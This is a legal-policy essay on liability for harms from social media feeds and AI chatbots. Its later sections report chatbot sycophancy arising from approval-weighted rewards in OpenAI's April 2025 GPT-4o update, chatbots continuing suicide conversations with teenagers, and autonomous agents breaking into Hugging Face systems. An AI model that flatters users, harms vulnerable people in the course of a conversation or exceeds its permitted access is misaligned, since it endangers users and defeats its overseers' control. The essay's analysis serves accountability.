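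A failure-to-warn claim depends largely on what the company knew. Research that finds a harm can create a duty to warn even where Section 230 protects the company's decision to keep ranking posts the same way. Surveys and experiments are probably better evidence of the company's knowledge than moderation records, because a company that learns of a danger by reviewing posts can argue that it was acting as a publisher.

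The next table applies these rules to a teenager who uses the feed from the two-post example.

| Claim | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The feed showed her post A, which harmed her | Usually bars it | Strong defence if the harm comes from lawful speech |
| Notifications and endless scroll kept her awake | Courts disagree | Unsettled |
| Ranking by time alone made her use compulsive | Courts disagree | Left open in *Moody* |
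| The company knew of the danger and didn't warn her | Often no bar | Company may object to being made to speak |
| The company falsely said the feed was safe | No bar, because the statement is its own | Weak defence if the statement was misleading advertising |

A warning claim can still raise constitutional problems. In an earlier case over SB 976, Judge Davila blocked a section that required companies to make disclosures. A successful warning claim also doesn't require the company to change its objective.

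Massachusetts chose not to bring a failure-to-warn claim, and its deception claims rest on what Meta said. In Nevada's case against Meta, the state's high court let design, deception and failure-to-warn claims all continue (Meta, *Application for Extension of Time*, 2026).

### Can anyone sue over design without suing over speech?

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), imagines an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get addicted to it, even with the same endless scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications. He concludes that these features harm people only through the content they deliver, so a lawsuit over design is really a lawsuit over speech. Meta argued similarly against the Los Angeles verdict, saying that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content and not to the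 platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

Masnick also points out that every website has to present posts in some order. If each such choice can lead to a lawsuit, Section 230 protects very little, and small sites are in more danger than Meta. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that the cost of fighting these cases will lead services to remove users' speech or filter it in advance.

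That fear is reasonable for claims over particular posts. Suppose 1,000 teenagers watch a three-minute video about recovering from an eating disorder, and the company earns a cent a minute from each, or $30 in total. If each viewing carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $50,000 claim, the expected cost is $50. The company would avoid an expected loss of $20 by hiding the video, even if it helps nearly everyone who watches it, because the company isn't paid for that help.

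The paint example shows that harm requires interesting content, but design could still matter. A slot machine that never paid out wouldn't be addictive either, yet the timing of its payouts makes a difference. A company can test a feature such as autoplay by running an A/B test in which both groups get the same pool of posts but only one group has autoplay. If that group sleeps less, autoplay is a cause. The company can turn autoplay off without deleting any posts, so liability for autoplay gives it little reason to remove lawful speech.

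This reply works less well for ranking. Changing the objective changes which posts people see, so a difference between the two groups could come from the posts themselves. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that supported California in the SB 976 case, argues that maximising engagement is content-agnostic, meaning that the objective does not depend on what a post says (EPIC (2026)). This is a fair description of the objective, but the results can still favour some kinds of content over others. Critics therefore have their strongest argument when a plaintiff blames the formula for the kind of posts it selected, and a much weaker one when the claim concerns notifications or autoplay.

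Under the Massachusetts court's approach, Section 230 would still give companies a defence to claims over harm from what users post. The court went through a long list of earlier cases in which the statute had protected companies, and distinguished nearly all of them because the harm came from users' posts. Some criticism of the ruling is therefore overstated, including Goldman's claim in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the court severely limited the statute in Massachusetts, or perhaps eliminated it.

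In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights, Users' Interests*, Calvert (2026) objects that Davila's ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content. Davila answered that they can search for it. YouTube has 20 billion videos, so search is a poor substitute for recommendations, though the law also lets minors follow the creators they choose.

### What is on appeal

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's and TikTok's appeals from Gonzalez Rogers's later rulings without deciding whether she had applied Section 230 correctly. It held that the statute is a defence to liability and doesn't protect a company from being sued, so the companies generally can't appeal until there is a final judgment. The Massachusetts court had reached the opposite conclusion in April, which is why it could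 hear Meta's appeal before trial. A company that can't appeal early is more likely to have to hand over its internal research documents, whatever an appeals court later decides about Section 230.

That same month, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review the Nevada and Massachusetts rulings. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in the Nevada case, Meta asks how Section 230 applies to claims like these. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that the petition also raises the First Amendment. The Massachusetts petition concerns Section 230, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026). Volokh's *Massachusetts High Court* (2026) points out that the state's high court had left any First Amendment defence for later. Meta has since raised one in the trial court.

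The companies have also appealed Davila's ruling to the Ninth Circuit. He refused to block the California rules during the appeals, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In a 2025 case over the same law, the Ninth Circuit described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' revealed preferences. In the new appeals, the court could decide where on that spectrum a feed built to maximise engagement falls.

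## When are executives and directors responsible?

The companies will pay if they lose their appeals. None of the 2026 verdicts requires Zuckerberg himself to pay, although he received several of the findings and rejected some of the fixes. Whether an executive or director is personally responsible depends on who brings the case, because users, shareholders and governments have to prove different things.

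### Taking part in the wrong

A user who sues an executive has to show that the executive personally took part in the wrong, for example by ordering or approving it. She can't sue someone just for running the company that hurt her.

Directors can sometimes be personally liable for failing to act. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman who had been burgled asked the board of her housing complex for better outdoor lighting. The board didn't provide it, and ordered her to stop using lights she had put up herself. Soon afterwards an intruder raped and robbed her in her home. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally. It held that directors can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that a hazard under their control could injure someone and carelessly failed to deal with it. The plaintiff must also show that a prudent person with the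 directors' knowledge would have acted differently.

An executive might meet that test if they control a feed's formula, read that diet videos make a fifth of teenage viewers feel worse, and change nothing. But the test is easier to apply to a few neighbours deciding about a light than to a company where several teams have to agree on a ranking change.

The plaintiffs who sued Zuckerberg in Oakland alleged that people had repeatedly warned him that Instagram and Facebook weren't safe for children, and that he ignored the findings and didn't share them. In April 2024 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had no personal duty to disclose safety information without a "special relationship" with users (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

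The plaintiffs then argued that Mark Zuckerberg was the "guiding spirit" behind Meta's own concealment. In November 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument too, in 25 lawsuits, writing that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient" (Insurance Journal (2024)). According to Courthouse News, she found that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged any instance in which he directed anyone to suppress important information. She added that discovery might reveal a more active role, but the complaints fell short of the standard in all thirteen jurisdictions involved.

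Those rulings were about concealment. The evidence that Zuckerberg took part in design decisions is stronger, since he personally decided in 2020 to allow filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. A user harmed by one of those filters could say exactly what he approved. She would still have to prove that the filter made her ill, and she might gain little by suing him, because Meta can afford to pay. A whistleblower testified at the states' trial in August 2026 that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to prioritise children's safety, as reported in Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. Ignoring those calls is weaker evidence of participation than making a decision, though it might be enough under *Frances T.*

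### What directors owe the company

Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to its users. Shareholders usually enforce those duties through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company, as the *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) in one such suit against Meta's directors explains. A teenager hurt by Meta's feed therefore gets nothing from the suit.

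The most important duty for harm findings is the duty of oversight under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it paid doctors for referrals. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. In 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court said directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring signs of serious trouble. Both kinds of breach require bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

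*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board that allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results, but the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it.

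In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors on both grounds after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. In a 2023 case over sexual harassment at McDonald's, another judge held that officers also have a duty of oversight. An officer's duty usually covers only her own area, but it includes reporting red flags upwards. The judge later dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

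### Is a harm finding a red flag?

Food safety and aviation are heavily regulated, so a director who hears about listeria knows that the company may be breaking the law. She can't infer the same from a survey in which a fifth of viewers feel worse, because showing them the videos may be legal.

In Delaware, whether directors are liable can depend on whether the company broke the law or only ran a business risk. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to get into its customers' systems. The directors had done little about cybersecurity, but the company hadn't broken any law that required more, and the judge doubted that failing to monitor a business risk was enough to make them liable. On that reasoning, research showing that a company's systems cause harm would be weak grounds for holding its directors liable without evidence that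 the company was also breaking the law.

Research that finds a harm is a stronger warning to directors if the company has told the public the opposite, since deceiving consumers is illegal. Court decisions can also change what such research means for directors. At least while the New Mexico ruling of August 2026 stands, Meta's directors can hardly treat new research on compulsive use as a purely commercial matter.

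Even then, the duty doesn't require much of a response. Suppose the board hears about the two posts and asks managers to act, and the managers add a penalty with λ at 3. The user still sees post A, but the directors have responded to the warning. A court would probably not find bad faith unless the directors knew the penalty changed nothing. It would probably not find bad faith either if they honestly decided to wait for a better study.

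### The suits against Meta's directors

The oversight suit that went furthest against Meta's board was about privacy. Shareholders accused the directors of failing to stop repeated violations, including those involving the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, and of agreeing to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion. The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had to testify. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that a Delaware court approved a payment of $190 million, less than 3% of what the shareholders originally sought, and that insurers will pay it.

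This was the first *Caremark* case to reach trial. When it settled, no shareholder had ever won a claim of a total lack of oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) concluded that the limits of directors' liability remained unsettled. The settlement included changes to Meta's whistleblower programme and its standards for independent directors, according to the *Case Study* by Scott+Scott, a law firm for the shareholders.

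In another Delaware suit, shareholders accuse Meta's leaders of failing to deal with human trafficking and child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Meta argued that the shareholders should first have asked the board to act, as the law normally requires. They replied that asking would have been futile because the directors were defendants who faced a substantial likelihood of liability, and they said Meta had already suffered from a lower share price, legal costs and damage to its reputation (Fortune (2024)). The court paused the suit while related cases continued in California and Texas, according to Law360's *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue*.

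Shareholders can now point to a much larger loss, Meta's settlement of about $17 billion with the states, but a large loss doesn't prove bad faith. A federal judge approved the settlement on 26 August 2026 as a consent judgment, which a court can enforce as its own order, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026).

Shareholders can't easily vote the directors out either. *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion* (Behar, 2026) puts Zuckerberg's holding at 13% of the company but about 61% of the votes. If Meta pays the full $17.1 billion, he would bear about $2.2 billion of it through his shares, and the other shareholders would bear $14.9 billion. Behar runs a shareholder group that has filed several proposals on user safety. He says one on content governance in 2021 won 63.1% of the independent vote, but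 only 19% once Zuckerberg's votes were included.

### What Meta told investors

Investors can also sue over false statements, and they keep any money they recover. After Haugen's disclosures in 2021, two pension funds sued Meta and eleven of its executives, challenging 60 statements made that year. The statements concerned prominent users' exemptions from content rules, the feed's algorithm and content moderation, Instagram's effect on young people, and duplicate accounts.

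In September 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín let claims over 14 statements proceed. Twelve of the statements were about young people, including an assurance that Meta never compromised on their safety. Her reasoning in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) shows how hard it is to base a case against a particular executive on an internal finding.

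The investors pointed out that all Meta employees had access to the research, but the judge held that access didn't show that any executive had read it. The investors also cited a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg, but didn't say what the research behind it contained. His testimony to Congress about research he had seen did count against him. The judge inferred from remarks like these that he and two other executives knew about the findings.

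Mosseri had said that research on Instagram and teenage girls' mental health found "quite small" effects in both directions. The judge found that the investors had adequately alleged this was false or misleading, given Meta's internal research. But she dismissed him from the case because he had referred to outside research, and that didn't show he knew about Meta's own. The claim over his statement continued against Meta, Zuckerberg and the other two. The documents in the school districts' brief suggest that Mosseri knew about at least some internal research, such as the tests of hidden like counts, so a more detailed complaint might have kept him in the case.

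The claims about the algorithm failed at that stage because they relied on internal reports from 2017 to 2019 to challenge statements made in 2021. The judge added that a company can truthfully say it is working to reduce harmful content even if its algorithm has harmful side effects. Securities law is therefore poorly suited to challenging the unchanged formula, unless someone at the company makes a specific statement about what the formula does.

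A senior position matters more in this case than in the users' cases because federal securities law makes people who control a violator liable alongside it. The judge accepted the executives' titles and responsibilities as enough to allege control at this stage.

In December 2025 the funds asked to represent all affected investors. They argued that the disclosures had cut Meta's stock value by more than 14%, according to MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025). In February 2026 they filed a new complaint that revived the algorithm claims and added others about encryption and age checks. On 30 March Meta asked the judge to dismiss it. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's first-quarter accounts, lists no ruling on that request.

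Saying nothing about a rejected fix is legally safer than making a false statement. In October 2024 another federal judge dismissed a shareholder's suit over Meta's description of its child safety work. He found no economic loss, and held that securities law didn't require Meta to list every protection it had decided not to adopt (Insurance Journal, 2024).

### The president and the warehouse

Under one rule of criminal law, a manager's position can matter more than what she knew. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to him after inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He asked his head of legal affairs, who told him that the local manager was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found rodents again. A jury convicted Park,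 and the court fined him $250.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager commits the offence if her position gave her the authority to prevent or correct the violation and she didn't do so. She has a defence if she was powerless to prevent the violation.

Béjar's message to Zuckerberg is a bit like the letter to Park, but the doctrine only makes a manager liable for an offence that already exists. It was so strict in Park's case because storing food in those conditions was a crime even if nobody knew about the rodents. Most crimes require knowledge or intent, and no comparable federal offence covers a feed that recommends lawful but upsetting posts. The doctrine also applies to pollution, because some environmental statutes name responsible corporate officers. Courts are uneasy about using the doctrine to send people to prison. In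 2016 a divided appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, partly because they had been careless themselves.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, if a social media company disobeys certain child safety orders from the regulator, a senior officer whose neglect contributed to the offence can also be guilty. A research report that finds a harm is not such an order.

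Civil regulators can also act against individuals. In 2023 the FTC finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, and its chief executive. The FTC alleged that he knew about security problems two years before a data breach and didn't fix them. The order imposes security duties on him even if he moves to another company.

### One report on its way up

Suppose a researcher sends the survey on diet videos to the vice-president in charge of the feed, and it then goes to the chief executive and the board. The company counts as knowing the finding as soon as the researcher does, but each person's risk of personal liability depends on what that person can do about it.

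| Who has the report | What could make that person liable | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Very little, since she doesn't control the formula | Probably nobody |
| Vice-president | Deciding to leave the formula alone | Injured users |
| Vice-president | Hiding a serious red flag from her superiors in bad faith | Shareholders, for the company |
| Chief executive | Blocking a fix | Injured users |
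| Chief executive | Telling investors that research found no such harm | Investors |
| Directors | Knowingly ignoring signs that the company is breaking the law | Shareholders, for the company |

The vice-president can reduce her exposure to shareholder claims by passing the report on, which increases the exposure of the people above her. Passing it on doesn't protect her much against claims by users if she could have changed the formula herself. If she withholds the report, the directors are fairly safe, unless they never tried to set up a system that would have brought it to them.

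### The researcher's position

The researcher who finds the harm is more likely to be fired than to be held liable in court. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud or certain other violations, even if they only tell a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers larger remedies, as well as rewards, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that its protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). California also protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a manager or an agency.

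These laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and an employee who reports that diet videos make a fifth of teenage viewers feel worse is describing harm, which is not necessarily lawbreaking. She is in a stronger position if she adds that the company has told investors the opposite. Haugen did this in eight complaints to the SEC alleging that Meta had misled the public and investors, according to *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a case summary by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G. Going to the press is riskier. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect two Boeing auditors who lost their jobs after talking to a newspaper.

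She would also have to show that the managers who punished her knew about her report. Meta has asked a judge to permanently dismiss the fourth version of a retaliation complaint by a former head of security at its messaging service, WhatsApp, arguing in part that he hasn't shown that the managers responsible knew about his protected activity, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. If her report goes no further than her immediate supervisor, it may therefore not protect her from a manager higher up, even though it may give the company knowledge of the harm.

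## Do the same rules reach AI chatbots?

A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its own answers. But developers optimise both for a measure, which for chatbots often includes users' approval. Families and state governments have begun to sue chatbot companies over suicides, delusions and dangerous advice, largely with the same claims that earlier plaintiffs brought against Meta.

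### How training can reward flattery

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then shows it examples of good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and the developer scores them, often using another model that predicts what people would prefer. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

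People tend to like being agreed with, so rewarding a model for approval can teach it to flatter. This is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

Suppose a user asks whether to put his savings into a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for how much users like it. A flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The developer adds the two scores together, with a weight *w* on approval:

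reward = quality + *w* × approval

The answers tie when 8 + 4*w* = 6 + 9*w*, which gives *w* = 0.4. Training favours the candid answer below that weight and the flattering one above it. An engineer who raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.5 to make the chatbot more pleasant therefore switches training to the flattering answer, perhaps without having thought about flattery.

Such a change is harder to undo in a chatbot than in a feed. A ranking formula runs every time the feed fills a slot, so a new penalty affects the next post. A chatbot's reward shapes the model during training, before anyone talks to it. To undo the effect, the developer has to retrain the model, go back to an older one, or edit the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

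### The update that felt slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

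OpenAI had several sources of information before the release:

| Source | What it showed | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results | Favoured release |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | No problem reported | Did not block release |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Favoured release |
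| Expert testers' impressions | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Considered, then overruled |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | Not yet part of the release process | None |

None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the model's good results on its measures against some experienced testers' bad feeling about it, and decided to release the model.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

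The testers' unease wasn't quite a harm finding, since nobody had measured harm to a user and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But it reached whoever made the decision, unlike a report that never leaves the research team. Others in the company had better evidence of the danger. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. A jury could conclude that a careful company would have tested for it, which would be enough for constructive knowledge. Recklessness would be much harder to prove from the words "slightly off", and OpenAI could point out that it withdrew the update within days.

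On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that chatbot sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. A plaintiff hurt by a sycophantic chatbot after that date can quote this statement.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight, and let some users try new models early. Most importantly, it said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests looked good, a constraint that was missing in April. This promise is also a public statement about safety, so a state could sue OpenAI for deception if it released a model over similar objections without following the process it described.

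### Is a chatbot a product, and are its answers speech?

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, along with the app's two founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the app as a product for her product liability claims because those claims concerned specific design features.

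Character Technologies also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge allowed the company to raise its users' rights, but wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal that ruling early. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

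The speech question is therefore open, and it may be harder than for feeds. Judge Davila thought a feed built on users' behaviour did not express anyone's view of what is good. A developer that writes detailed rules for its model's tone and values has a better claim to be expressing something than one that trains only on thumbs-up ratings. But nobody at the company chose or even read the words a particular user saw.

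Section 230 should matter less for chatbots, because a chatbot writes its own answers, even though it learned from other people's text and responds to what the user writes. Developers may still invoke the statute, but a plaintiff suing over a chatbot has less need to separate harm caused by design from harm caused by content, a distinction that was very important in the Massachusetts case against Meta.

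### What OpenAI's own systems recorded

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He died about two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it can't have contributed. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and their case depends heavily on what the company could see.

Tech Policy Press summarised the figures in the complaint. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

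These flags concerned one boy over several months, which helps the parents argue that his death was foreseeable. Surveys like Meta's can show that a product hurts some share of teenagers, but they can't identify which ones.

It is less clear that anyone at OpenAI knew about him. A program produced the flags, and the figures don't show that any employee looked at them. Under Diamantis's theory of the extended corporate mind, the company would know what its servers recorded. Ordinary imputation requires that a person had the knowledge, so the parents would be safer arguing that OpenAI should have known. If a company builds a system to detect people in danger, a jury will probably ask why nobody acted on what the system detected.

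The parents' second claim about knowledge concerns OpenAI's decisions before Adam's death. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o knowing that features which encouraged emotional reliance would endanger minors without added safeguards. In their amended complaint of October 2025, they say that OpenAI revised its Model Spec two months before Adam died and removed suicide and self-harm from a list of disallowed content, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). They also say that OpenAI had earlier told the model to stay in such conversations, and only secondarily not to encourage self-harm.

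If they can prove this, OpenAI will look a little like the Australian college that removed its checks on enrolment. But OpenAI may have relaxed its rule for an innocent reason, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide can't help people who need to talk about it. The company's internal messages about the change should show whether it was thinking of those people or of engagement.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT didn't cause the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The earlier thoughts are serious evidence on causation, although in California his parents need only show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor. The referrals suggest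 that the model often responded as it should, but also that it repeatedly detected that Adam was in danger and then continued the conversation.

### Where the California cases stand

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve cases, including *Raine*, on 3 February and paused them until a judge took charge. OpenAI supported coordination and Adam's father opposed it. The lawyers who asked for it blamed the same design features in each of their cases, including sycophancy, persistent memory for personal details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to prolong conversations.

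Judge Ethan Schulman, who is now in charge, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the cases, which are against Microsoft as well as OpenAI, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None has produced a verdict, and the parties are still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service". If OpenAI won that argument, it would avoid strict liability, but the families could still argue that it had been careless.

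One of the newer cases may offer stronger evidence than *Raine* that OpenAI knew of the risk. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that conversations about ancient philosophy had persuaded Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT didn't end the conversation when he spoke of suicide, and later agreed to help him schedule posts to appear after his death. By the time he died, OpenAI had published its account of sycophancy and had been defending the Raines' lawsuit for eight months, so it can hardly claim it had no warning about such conversations, though it can still dispute what caused the death.

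Showing what a company should have known is harder when a user hurts somebody else. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company either. OpenAI's argument that it could not have known the gunman's plans depends on what he typed and whether its systems flagged it.

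### When nobody knows how to fix it

Meta's engineers could stop the angry reaction from raising a post's score by setting its weight to zero, but a chatbot has no such setting for flattery. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that when a model does something, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why. National Law Review, which quotes him, suggests the usual arguments about a feasible safer design may therefore not fit chatbots.

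This problem may be smaller than it seems. A plaintiff doesn't have to explain why the model wrote a sentence if she can show that another version of the model, or another training reward, produces fewer sentences like it. For the April 2025 update, the safer design was the model OpenAI had been running a week earlier.

In August 2025 OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5, had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance, according to Fortune (2025). If training can make such failures rarer but can't eliminate them, the company knows that some users will still get bad answers. The law of negligence doesn't require perfection, so the company could argue that it did what was possible. But a careful company can also keep children off the product, add a separate filter, or delay the release.

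A chatbot filter is the closest equivalent to a hard cap on a feed, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in real danger, and that the filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990. A rule that ended every flagged conversation would therefore stop about eleven harmless ones for each one involving danger, including conversations with novelists and grieving relatives. It might also leave the person in danger with nobody to talk to.

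This is a good argument against acting drastically on one flag, but not against acting on 377. OpenAI could count flags for each user and send the worst cases to a trained person, without understanding why the model writes what it does. The Raines' lawyers will probably find this easier to defend than a claim that OpenAI should have trained a model that never fails. A drawback is that employees would read some users' most private conversations.

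### What governments are asking

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception. The states say that OpenAI presented its products as safe, particularly to parents, while whistleblowers and others inside the company were pointing out dangers. They also say the company broke a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Florida had filed a similar case in June.

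The states treat sycophancy as a way to increase engagement, as earlier plaintiffs treated endless scroll. OpenAI's account of April 2025 only partly supports this. The reward it added was based on user ratings, not time spent, and a user can like an answer and then close the app. But the company also looked at "usage patterns" in its A/B tests, so engagement could have influenced which model it released even if no reward signal measured it.

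A year earlier, in September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they don't mean that it suspected any company of breaking the law. But the answers could show what each company had tested for and found. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm.

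### Publishing the bad news

Plaintiffs needed leaks and court orders to learn what Meta's researchers had found. AI developers publish some of their own adverse findings, which plaintiffs can quote directly. These findings appear in system cards (reports on a model's testing, published at its release) and in broader risk reports. Some state laws now require disclosures of this kind.

A finding in a system card settles most questions about whether employees' knowledge counts as the company's. The company approved the document, so it can't claim that only a junior researcher knew of the result, and the publication date establishes when it knew. A plaintiff still has to show that the finding covers the danger that hurt her. For example, a card reporting that a model flattered users in a test about essays is weak evidence that the company knew the model would encourage a teenager's suicidal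 thoughts.

Plaintiffs are already using such disclosures. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions that its autonomous agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five developers under California's unfair competition law over similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July break-in until days after it happened. If so, OpenAI may not have known about the break-in while it was happening, but it would already know about the risk if its agents did it again.

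Publishing a failure rate also protects a company, because it is hard to accuse the company of hiding it. Claims for deception and securities fraud become weaker, unless the company's advertising contradicts the report. A jury may also be less likely to find conscious disregard if the report describes what the company did about the problem. But a plaintiff's lawyer can use the published rate against the company. If a card reports unsafe answers in one of every 1,000 test conversations about self-harm, and the model has a million such conversations a week, the lawyer can tell the jury that the company expected 1,000 unsafe answers a week. The company would reply that its tests were harder than ordinary use, which may well be true.

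The developer may also argue that it warned users by publishing the finding. That argument seems weak for most users, since a teenager doing homework won't read a long technical report first. A court may ask why the developer put the information only in a PDF when it could show a warning in the chat window as soon as its classifier flags a message.

California courts generally don't require a maker to warn skilled users about dangers they already know or should know about. A business customer that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model can be expected to read the system card and might count as warned about the dangers it describes, but a child who uses the app would not.

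## Does liability make companies study harms or avoid studying them?

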